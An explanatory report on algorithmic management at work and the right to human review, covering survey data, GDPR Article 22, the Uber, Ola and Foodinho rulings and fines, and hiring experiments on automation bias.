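# Human-in-command at work: the right to have algorithmic decisions reviewed, and whom the reviewer represents

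## What human-in-command means in the workplace

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do or support a manager's tasks, such as assigning work, monitoring, rating, disciplining and dismissing. Ride-hailing and delivery apps made it familiar, and ordinary employers have since adopted it, partly because their existing office software now includes these features. Human-in-command is the principle that people decide whether and how to use such systems, and make the final decisions that affect work. European and international bodies have endorsed the principle since 2017. Some laws now give workers a right to have a person review the software's decisions, though how much this right helps them depends on what the reviewer can change.

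In an imaginary case, an employer uses software to rate a worker. Her score drops and she gets a formal warning. The score stays low, and the employer dismisses her. *Regulating algorithmic management* (Adams-Prassl, Abraha, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2023) uses the case up to the warning to explain what a right of review would have to do; the dismissal, added here, is the next step in the same procedure. Perhaps the manager who signed the letter could have changed the result, if he had the time to read the file and the standing to disagree with it. Perhaps someone in the personnel department who heard her appeal could have changed it. But other people had decided months earlier what the score would count and how low was too low, and some of them may work for the software company and have never heard of her.

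### How common algorithmic management is

The most detailed figures come from an employer survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2024, mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries answered for workplaces of 20 or more people. They reported which of 15 uses of algorithmic management their firms had, from drawing up work schedules to sanctioning poor performance, and a firm with at least one counted as an adopter. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) analyses the answers, and a shorter OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, gives the main results.

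A firm needs very little software to be counted as a user. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* that a French firm with a rota tool and an American firm that analyses conversations, tracks speed and automates sanctions both count. The countries differ much more in what firms do with the software than in whether they have any.

| Share of firms with | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
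|---|---|---|---|
| any tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| any tool to evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| a tool to sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The last row comes from Stan's news report. The OECD's brief gives only an overall figure for sanctioning tools, 14 per cent, which matches the unweighted average of Stan's figures for the six countries. According to Stan, the OECD attributes the gap to differences in regulation, but in the brief the OECD also mentions the attitudes of firms and workers and the state of dialogue between them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effects of these factors.

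Managers' doubts about the tools matter more for review than the adoption rates do. Among managers whose firms use the tools, 28 per cent reported that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27 per cent that they could not follow the logic of the tool's decisions or recommendations. Nearly two thirds had at least one concern of this sort. Yet 60 per cent also thought the tools had improved their decisions, because they had more information, worked faster and had more autonomy. A manager can find a tool useful on most days and still be unable to tell a worker why it marked her down. A dismissed worker would normally turn to these managers first, and a manager who cannot follow the score is in a poor position to notice that it is wrong.

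Other surveys give lower totals. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), compared several, with figures ranging from 14.5 per cent of firms in a 2024 survey of European enterprises to an average of 51.3 per cent in a European Commission opinion poll (Eurobarometer). It urged caution with all of them because they differ in wording, coverage and respondents. The OECD's definition is especially wide. It covers the mere collection of data about workers, as well as much software that is not AI, which rules written only for AI do not apply to.

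In October 2026, the Commission published a newer Eurobarometer on small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42 per cent of them already use AI or algorithmic management. That figure combines the two, and the most common use was customer service, so it does not measure how many firms manage staff with software. Of the users, 36 per cent monitored performance and productivity, and 30 per cent planned logistics and staff schedules. Of all the companies, 49 per cent did not trust such systems with decisions about staff.

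The companies also described only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated, while 61 per cent said that AI helps them to decide. These are employers' own descriptions and cover decisions of every kind. An employer also has no obvious reason to call a decision fully automated when a manager has clicked "approve". But if the figure is even roughly right, a rule against decisions made without any human would change little, because a person is usually involved already. The question to examine is whether that person has any effect on the result.

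### One phrase, two meanings

The phrase "human-in-command" entered European policy through the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil-society groups. On 31 May 2017, its members adopted an opinion on AI, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (in Polish), by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The opinion covered eleven areas of concern, including safety, warfare and work. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, Catelijne Muller, the workers' group member who drafted the opinion, said people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used", including which tasks to hand over at all. Muller's use of the phrase therefore covers more than the ability to switch AI off.

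Muller also used the phrase more narrowly. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports that Muller wanted a human to decide where the risk is high, possibly with a machine's help. In other cases a machine might decide, provided that a human could explain its reasons, which required someone to be "in command". So even its first advocate used the phrase to cover both the choice of whether to use a system and the duty to answer for what the system did.

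In January 2019 the Global Commission on the Future of Work used "human-in-command" in another sense. The International Labour Organization (ILO) had set up the commission. The ILO is the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, such as its 2026 convention on platform work. The commission's *Work for a brighter future* describes a human-in-command approach as one that ensures "the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings, not algorithms". Just before that passage, it says that the benefits of technology also depend on earlier choices about how people design jobs, and on detailed discussions between workers and management, but it does not call these human-in-command.

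A few months later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI moved back towards Muller's wider sense of the term. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* define human-in-command as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity and to decide when and how to use it, including whether to use it at all. The group kept a separate term, human-in-the-loop, for the narrower arrangement in which a person must intervene in each automated decision before it takes effect.

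So "human-in-command" can mean that people make each final decision, or that people decide whether and how to use the system. The dismissed worker could benefit from either principle without the other. Her employer might have imposed the software on everyone but read each file carefully before sending a dismissal letter. Or management and staff might have agreed on the software, including its threshold, and then let it issue dismissals without anyone reviewing them.

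In the second principle, Muller was speaking of what "we" as a society want from machines. In a firm, the employer decides which software to buy, so humans are in command in this sense whenever people acting for the employer make that choice. The principle adds something for workers only if the people who decide include workers or their representatives (a union, a works council or another body entitled to act for them). Employers may also have less control than they appear to. Adams-Prassl and colleagues note that most firms run software from outside suppliers, which makes it hard for managers to control the systems fully and sometimes even to understand them.

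In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 74 per cent of Europeans supported a ban on fully automated decisions at work, and 77 per cent supported involving workers in the design and adoption of technology.

### Before, in, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl and colleagues distinguish these ideas by treating an automated decision as a loop and asking where around it people can act. They find four places and propose a different legal rule for each.

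*Before the loop*, workers' representatives would have a right to information and consultation on the design, configuration and deployment of a system, and on later changes that affect working conditions. The authors concede that the maker of a standard office program could not practicably consult every workplace that will install it. But employers rarely use such programs without adjusting them, and a firm can consult when it decides which monitoring features to switch on and what to do with the results. For the dismissed worker, this was the only chance to argue about what the score should measure, or whether to have one.

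It is hard to say how often this happens. Almost two thirds of firms in the OECD survey reported consulting workers or their representatives. The unions' advisory committee at the OECD (TUAC) objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the consultations were mainly with managers. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence. They want collective bargaining over the system's introduction and design.

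A human *in the loop* has to act before a decision takes effect. For this role, Adams-Prassl and colleagues propose only a ban on automated termination of employment. They choose termination because it is uniquely harmful, and because employment law already requires a definite moment of dismissal, when a human can be required to act. They leave out other decisions because human attention is limited, and they expect that if a person must approve a large share of all decisions, fatigue will set in and rubber-stamping (approval without any real influence on the result) will become the norm.

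They also doubt that the existing European rule is adequate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by other legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. In their view, the contract exception leaves it unclear whether an automated dismissal is lawful.

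The word "solely" is also hard to apply. Suppose software sorts job applicants and a recruiter then reads the applications, but gives the bottom tenth less attention. It is not obvious whether the software or the recruiter rejected the people in that tenth. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) reproduces the guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 to stop employers from escaping Article 22 through token human involvement, the crudest form of evasion. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Authority and competence are separate requirements, since a junior manager may understand the score but have no power to depart from it, and a director may not know how to read it.

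By 2025 Adams-Prassl had become more sceptical of keeping a human in the loop, and wondered whether there should be a general right to a human decision at all. Adams-Prassl argues that human intervention can sometimes make matters worse, and that a single rule for credit, health care, public services and employment will be too vague for some of them and too detailed for others. But Adams-Prassl still considers a targeted ban on automated termination sensible.

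*After the loop*, the worker challenges a decision that has already been made, and a reviewer checks it. A reviewer is anyone who checks a decision about a particular worker, before or after it takes effect. A reviewer who finds a mistake can override the system, which means replacing or cancelling its output in that case. The override does not change the rules for the next worker or the score behind them.

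An overseer works *above the loop*, watching how a system performs across many decisions. Some errors are visible only at that level. If the score marks down everybody on the night shift, for example, each reviewer looking at a single file sees only a low number and a plausible reason for it. Adams-Prassl and colleagues want employers to carry out an impact assessment every year, consult workers' representatives on it, publish an edited version, and give the full one to the representatives and to regulators. The weakness of the proposal is that the employer assesses its own system, so much depends on what the representatives can see and whether anybody acts on what they find.

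### Explanation, hearing, review and correction

"The right to human review" often refers to several rights at once. Adams-Prassl and colleagues list five in their proposal for the stage after the loop. Two of these, contesting a decision and discussing its facts with a competent person, both give the worker a hearing. Counting them as one leaves four: a right to an explanation, a right to be heard, a right to a review, and a right to have a wrong decision corrected. An employer can grant some of these and withhold the rest.

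The proposal defines an explanation as a written account of the facts, circumstances and reasons that led to a decision. It would cover decisions that software supported as well as those it made alone. The GDPR mentions an explanation in recital 71, part of its preamble, but not among the safeguards in Article 22, and lawyers were still arguing in 2023 over whether the regulation created a right to one. An explanation doesn't change the decision by itself, but it lets the worker see what there is to dispute.

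The right to be heard goes further. Under Article 22, when an employer relies on the contract or consent exceptions, the worker may express her point of view and contest the decision. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would have her discuss the facts, and add to them, with a competent person who has authority in the matter. Her account matters because a score contains only what the software recorded. If she was slow in March because her scanner kept failing or she was training a new colleague, the data may well not show it, and a reviewer who looks only at the data won't find out.

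A reviewer reconsiders the decision in light of what the worker has said. The narrowest review lets the reviewer check only whether the system had the right figures and applied its own rule. A worker who did miss her target will lose such a review, even if the target was unreasonable. Aloisi and De Stefano stress that a system can satisfy data protection law while imposing excessive targets or unfair schedules. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would therefore let the worker challenge the method as well, for instance by arguing that the score uses inappropriate criteria and cannot do what the employer bought it to do. Judging by the OECD's figures on tools that managers cannot follow, few managers could assess that alone.

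The right to correction is the easiest to lose. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. It is unclear whether it also obliges anyone to retake a decision based on that data, and some scholars interpret the case law to mean that it does not. The worker might therefore get the faulty scanner records corrected and still have the warning on her file. Adams-Prassl and colleagues would close this gap with a duty to recompute the result from the corrected data, and to rectify the decision if its facts or reasons turn out to be erroneous or unlawful. Without a duty of this kind, an employer could give her a clear explanation, listen to her objections, have a second manager review the file, and still dismiss her on a score that everyone involved knew was wrong.

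This leaves open whom the second manager works for. Article 22 provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", which at work will usually mean the employer, whereas Aloisi and De Stefano call for an independent review. Reviewers may answer to the employer, the worker or neither, and they may judge the same file differently as a result.

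## The Uber and Ola drivers: how a court tests whether a human really decided

Uber, a digital labour platform (a company that organises paid work through an app or website), closed the accounts of four drivers after concluding that they had committed fraud. Three were from the United Kingdom and one was based in Lisbon. The industry calls closing or suspending a worker's account "deactivation". The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that the software had only flagged suspected fraud, and that two employees had then investigated and made the decisions. Uber described these reviewers in much the same way to courts in Amsterdam in 2021 and 2023. The first court accepted that the employees had made the decisions, but the second did not accept this for three of the four drivers.

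The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain the data companies hold about them, brought the litigation in support of members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and a driver in Portugal. One case was about the deactivations. Another was about the software Uber used to match drivers with passengers, set fares and calculate ratings, and a third was about similar software at Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent.

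### What Article 22 covers

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how reliable they are or how well they will work.

One of Article 22's exceptions is for decisions that legislation authorises, and recital 71 gives fraud monitoring as an example. A company that relies instead on the exceptions for contracts or consent must offer human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process the data. The company therefore supplies the worker's reviewer, and the article does not require that person to be independent of the company.

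Article 22 does not apply if a person really took part before the decision was made, so the worker has none of its safeguards. If nobody did, the company needs one of the article's exceptions, and a worker whose employer relies on the contract or on consent can demand human intervention afterwards. A company that wants to avoid these duties therefore has an incentive to claim that a member of staff was involved.

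*Liable, but Not in Control?*, a 2019 paper by Ben Wagner, called this gap "quasi-automation". The term covers systems that are automated in all but name, where a person only rubber-stamps the result. Wagner's examples were self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records, and social media moderation. Wagner argued that in each case the law tries to regulate either a human or a machine and misses arrangements that are a bit of both. The conditions Wagner proposed for real human agency included enough time, suitable qualifications, access to the relevant information and the authority to change the decision.

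Europe's data protection authorities had tried to close the gap in their 2018 guidance, which requires a reviewer to have authority and competence and to consider all the relevant data. The passage that Adams-Prassl reproduces also gives a simpler test, under which a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result. The guidance adds that a company should record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in its assessment of data processing risks, which would have given it evidence to show a court.

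### Why Uber's account succeeded in 2021

Uber told the District Court that its software flagged signs of fraud for a specialised team. According to the law firm De Clercq's summary of Uber's account, the team investigated each sign using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and could confirm or rule out fraud. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. On 11 March 2021 the court held that this was meaningful human involvement.

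The court accepted this description without examining whether it was true. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that under Dutch civil procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. The court therefore found that the decisions were not fully automated and that the drivers had no right to information about the logic behind them. The paper treats this part of the case as clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions. Two years later the Court of Appeal disagreed, which suggests that a team's involvement can pass for human decision-making when nobody checks what its members did.

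The same court ruled on Ola that month. Ola's system automatically deducted money from drivers when it classed a ride as invalid. The court considered that these penalties affected drivers significantly because they changed their rights under their agreement with Ola, and it ordered the company to disclose the main criteria and the part each played. Gellert and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation under the GDPR. Drivers could therefore get an explanation for losing part of an Ola fare but not for losing their job with Uber, because two Uber employees had reportedly signed off the decision.

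The court was less receptive to complaints about the software that managed the drivers' daily work. It found that they had not shown significant effects from Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, or from the systems Ola used to assign trips, detect irregularities and profile each driver's earnings. One trip given to another driver is a small loss, and it is hard to prove how many such losses add up to a significant effect.

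A separate ruling against Uber that year is easy to confuse with these. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court annulled a group of deactivations because they were solely automated and gave Uber a week to undo them. A presentation on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, dates the judgment to 24 February 2021. It was a default judgment because Uber had not appeared to defend itself. The drivers won a stronger order than any that followed in the main litigation, but the judgment does not show what counts as human review, because nobody had argued that there was any.

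### What changed on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases. The drivers now argued directly that no human had meaningfully intervened, so Uber had to support its account. The fullest summary of what it offered is *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati.

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules, and two members of the operational risk team then made the final decision. On paper, this was close to what the regulators ask for. The reviewers were specialists, they could apparently confirm or reject a suspicion, and internal protocols required them to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

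The court wanted to know what the reviewers had done with these powers. It found that Uber had not explained how the reviewers had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. The messages that ended their work did not even specify what they were accused of.

According to an April 2023 summary of the judgment by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on labour law, Uber maintained that its reviewers in Kraków investigated every signal by hand. But the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Because Uber had not shown that the reviewers' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", the court treated the three decisions as solely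 automated and held that Uber had breached Article 22.

The fourth driver lost because the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and its message had described the conduct it objected to. Uber had used the same software and two-person rule in all four cases, so the interview was the main difference between this decision and the three that the court found to be automated.

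An interview with the driver is reasonable evidence that a human really decided, because the reviewer may learn things the software did not record, such as a closed road that explains a detour, and could then reach a different conclusion. But it does not prove that the reviewer was willing to do so, since a company could ring every driver and still confirm every signal. Figures showing how many flagged drivers the team cleared, and why, would be more convincing. If the team cleared almost nobody, the software might be very accurate or the team might not be reviewing anything, and a court would have to look at some of the files to tell which. Experiments on how often people catch a machine's mistakes give some reason to suspect that the team is not reviewing anything.

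Only Uber had the records that could have settled the matter. A driver cannot know how long someone in Kraków spent on a file, or what was on the screen. In 2021, it was enough for a company to say that its staff had decided, if nobody contradicted it. Since the 2023 judgment, the company must in practice be able to show how its staff affected the result. To benefit from this change, a worker has to dispute the company's account from the beginning, even if she has no evidence of her own.

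### What the drivers obtained

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose information, but not to take the drivers back. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences for them of a solely automated decision, and the three successful drivers were now entitled to that information.

Lawyers had disagreed about how much this right included, and some scholars held that a company need only describe in general how its system works, without explaining any particular decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), concludes that the Amsterdam court arguably required more than this. Companies had to disclose the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, with enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this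 would expose trade secrets. The court answered that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets.

The judgments also covered more than dismissal. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the court treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. The District Court had found no significant effect in several of these.

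*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU in October 2023, describes a new District Court ruling on two of the drivers. Uber had responded to the order to disclose information mainly by telling them more about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had called symbolic. It had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors that counted against them, and it argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge rejected that argument and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business and revenue model. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day, with no upper limit.

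ADCU was effectively a party to the dispute and its press release is partisan, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency, gives the same figures. Two and a half years after the first judgment, the drivers were still trying to enforce the first of four separate rights: to an explanation, a hearing, a review and a correction. The money compensated them in a way, but Uber owed it for disobeying the court, not for wrongly dismissing them.

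Metikoš mainly criticises the ruling for leaving some workers out. The court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, although it accepted that the Dutch wording of Article 15 could also cover others. Metikoš finds its arguments from the English and French versions unconvincing, and points out that in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the court's reading, a worker whose manager made the final decision after relying heavily on a score cannot use Article 15 to find out how the score worked. The driver whom Uber had interviewed had no right to an explanation for this reason, because the interview counted as human involvement.

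### The regulator's case against Uber

Drivers in France went through the regulators instead. A French human rights association complained on behalf of 171 of them, and the Dutch data protection authority investigated because of the location of Uber's headquarters. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that the case covered events between 2018 and 2022, that Uber had since stopped the violations, and that Uber had appealed.

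The Dutch authority objected to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and to both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator that worked on the case, gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority found that nobody was involved in the suspensions it examined, which is a stronger finding than the Court of Appeal's in 2023. In that case, two people in Kraków were supposed to be involved, and the question was whether they had done anything.

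Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters the fine was disproportionate. Uber also stressed that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. Even if this is right, it does not answer the finding on temporary suspensions. A review a few days later may prevent a dismissal, but the driver has already gone without income from the app because of an automated decision that no human had reviewed. Treating the suspension as a separate decision prevents a company from postponing human involvement until after the worker has lost income.

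The authority found that Uber's computers had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings, but Uber said that it had never automated such decisions. Uber also said that low ratings had led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed those cases. The appeal may well depend on the kind of evidence that Uber lacked in 2023.

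### When someone else calculates the score

Uber ran its own fraud software, but many employers buy scores from a supplier, so one company calculates the score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, dealt with this arrangement in a credit case in December 2023. A woman in Germany could not get a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and maintained that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

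The court rejected this defence in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the bank, which had decided, would not know how the score worked. In 2021 Gellert and colleagues had written that Article 22 arguably did not apply when a bank employee refused a loan on a system's recommendation, but after SCHUFA the employee's involvement does not by itself rule out Article 22.

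The ruling applies easily to employment. Suppose an outside supplier scores a firm's staff, and a manager dismisses those with the lowest scores. If the manager relies strongly on the scores, the supplier may already have made the decision for the purposes of Article 22, even though the manager signs the letters. The manager's involvement then no longer protects the supplier.

The meaning of "strongly" is much less clear. A manager who follows the score every time, without looking at anything else, surely draws strongly on it. One who departs from it in a tenth of cases might also do so, or might be exercising the independent judgment the law is meant to encourage. The case also involved two separate organisations, and the court's wording refers to a third party that receives the score. Whether the same reasoning covers a platform that passes a score from its own software to its own staff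 is open to argument, although it would be strange if a company could escape the rule by both producing the score and acting on it.

If the supplier made the decision, the safeguard of human intervention "on the part of the controller" would seem to mean intervention by the supplier's staff. They could recalculate a worker's score, but they could not give her the job back. She would need someone at her employer to do that, and the employer might insist that it did not make the decision.

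Adams-Prassl thinks the ruling has, if anything, added to the confusion. The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Adams-Prassl still sees no settled answer on whether the article is best understood as an individual right or a general ban, and finds that national regulators and courts contradict one another even on its basic scope. The distinction matters considerably in practice because a ban lets a regulator act against a whole system, as the Dutch authority did, whereas an individual right requires each worker to find out about the decision and object to it.

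The CJEU was clearer about explanations. In February 2025 it ruled on another credit case, involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a customer who had been refused a cheap mobile phone contract. It held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form that person can understand. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. This supports the Amsterdam court's view that a company cannot simply refuse to explain.

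### Foodinho: no way to reach a human

In Italy, the dispute was about what happened after the software had made its decision. Couriers for Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company, booked their shifts through an app, which let couriers with higher "excellence" scores book earlier. A low score could therefore reduce a courier's income without a dismissal, because it left them only the shifts that others had not taken.

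In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a platform with about 19,000 riders, €2.6 million. It treated the company's system as automated decision-making with significant effects. It found that Foodinho had no proper procedures for riders to obtain human intervention, express their views or contest decisions, including decisions to exclude them from work, and had not ensured that the system's results were accurate.

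The Garante thus found a significant effect in the distribution of work a few months after the Amsterdam District Court had found none in the assignment of trips. They were looking at different systems, and in different ways. The Dutch drivers had to prove what the software had done to them individually, whereas the Garante could examine how the whole system shared out work among thousands of people.

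The second case began in October 2022, when a young rider was killed in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Glovo's system afterwards sent a message deactivating his account for breach of its terms. No one who had looked at the circumstances would have sent it. The Garante opened an investigation, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It found that the company was still scoring riders and assigning orders automatically without the safeguards of Article 22, and ordered it to rewrite the messages it sent when blocking or deactivating accounts.

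The second fine was nearly twice the first, but the finding on human intervention was much the same as three years earlier. This suggests that fines, at least on this scale, have limited effect. Wording also matters, because a right to reach a person is of little use to a rider whose only notice is a standard message that presents the matter as closed. Uber had likewise told its drivers that its decisions were final, with no possibility of reactivation.

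### Changes to the test

Regulators have become more specific about what can make a review meaningless. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers reviewers' working conditions as well as their formal powers, and warns that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect the outcome. Under this approach, a company whose reviewer is competent and has full authority could still fail the test if she has two minutes per file and a screen that shows little except the score.

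The United Kingdom has put the test into legislation and reduced the protections that depend on it. In 2023 James Farrar, ADCU's general secretary, complained that a government bill would dismantle the protections the drivers had just used. That bill lapsed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change, replacing Article 22 in British law from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Much as in SCHUFA, which does not bind British courts, the more the profile determines the decision, the harder it is to call the human's part meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard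 without a new act.

The larger change is that British law now generally allows companies to make significant decisions by software alone, with tight restrictions only on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or trade union membership. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention, again from the controller. A British driver in the same position as the three who won in Amsterdam could no longer object simply because software had closed her account. She would depend on the quality of a later review by someone the platform had chosen.

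The European Commission has proposed a smaller step in the same direction. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital laws, would rewrite the opening of Article 22. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It would instead list the conditions under which companies may make them. The three conditions would stay the same: a contract, legislation or explicit consent. But the text would add that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

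A driver can now argue that a platform with a risk team in Kraków had no need to leave the decision to software. The Commission's proposed wording would remove that argument, though the worker could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would both have to agree to the change. The change would matter most to workers in ordinary firms, because the Platform Work Directive already requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account.

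## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Uber lost on appeal largely because it could not show how its reviewers had affected the results. Experiments can supply such evidence, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong or biased and can count how often people follow them. Most experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to disregard a machine's good advice, often after seeing it make a mistake. Both can harm workers, since a reviewer who ignores the software may act on his own prejudice instead.

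The experiments closest to a dismissal review are about hiring. In both, a person looks at a file with a machine's verdict attached and decides whether to accept the verdict. But in hiring, the reviewer doesn't know the applicant, and nobody has accused the applicant of anything.

### Professionals with fair and biased advice

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment on hiring and lending decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It had already asked 528 members of the public to do a task. In the hiring version, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending version, they received money and decided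 how much to pay back. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system, which used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had affected the grade.

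The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when a system graded one candidate well above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. But the advice still changed who got the job or the loan. When they decided alone, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they favoured men. The fair system did not reduce their bias over nationality.

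People could ignore so much of the advice and still absorb its bias because a small push in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, can change the overall result. A professional in this experiment could have absorbed the bias and still truthfully said that she often disagreed with the software.

The professionals' frequent disagreement with the systems did not improve their choices. Most would have earned more by following either system every time. That advantage may be inflated because the researchers did not test their systems on a separate set of applicants, but it is a reason not to treat frequent disagreement as a sign of careful review. In the JRC's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The task was artificial, however. In follow-up sessions, participants saw its relevance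 to their work but questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations.

### Four minutes for five résumés

Advice had a much stronger effect in a University of Washington study. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States online and got usable data from 528. In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate's résumé was written for a different job.

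The first round had no AI advice. In the others, a simulated system recommended candidates evenly, with moderate racial bias modelled on real AI systems, or with severe bias. In the severe condition, it recommended every qualified candidate from one group and nobody from the other.

Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was moderately biased, the researchers found no significant difference between it and participants' choices. When it was severely biased, participants choosing for high-status jobs preferred the recommended group about 90 per cent of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the remaining 10 per cent indicates that people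 may recognise the bias, but not strongly enough to cancel it out.

The design of the task explains some of these numbers. Participants could pick only three people, so they had to reject at least one of the four good candidates and could use the recommendation to break the tie. Following it was not a mistake in any single round. The discrimination became visible only when the researchers added up many rounds, which an overseer can do but a reviewer with one file cannot. The study therefore shows how far advice can move people when the evidence points neither way, but not that they would ignore clear evidence that a worker was innocent.

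The unqualified candidate was there to test attention. Participants chose this person in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15 per cent), which the researchers excluded. The figure of 90 per cent therefore comes from people who had at least noticed which résumé did not belong. The study was also limited because most participants were not professional recruiters, all the candidates were men, and an AI system had written their work histories. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, says that real hiring data is almost impossible to get.

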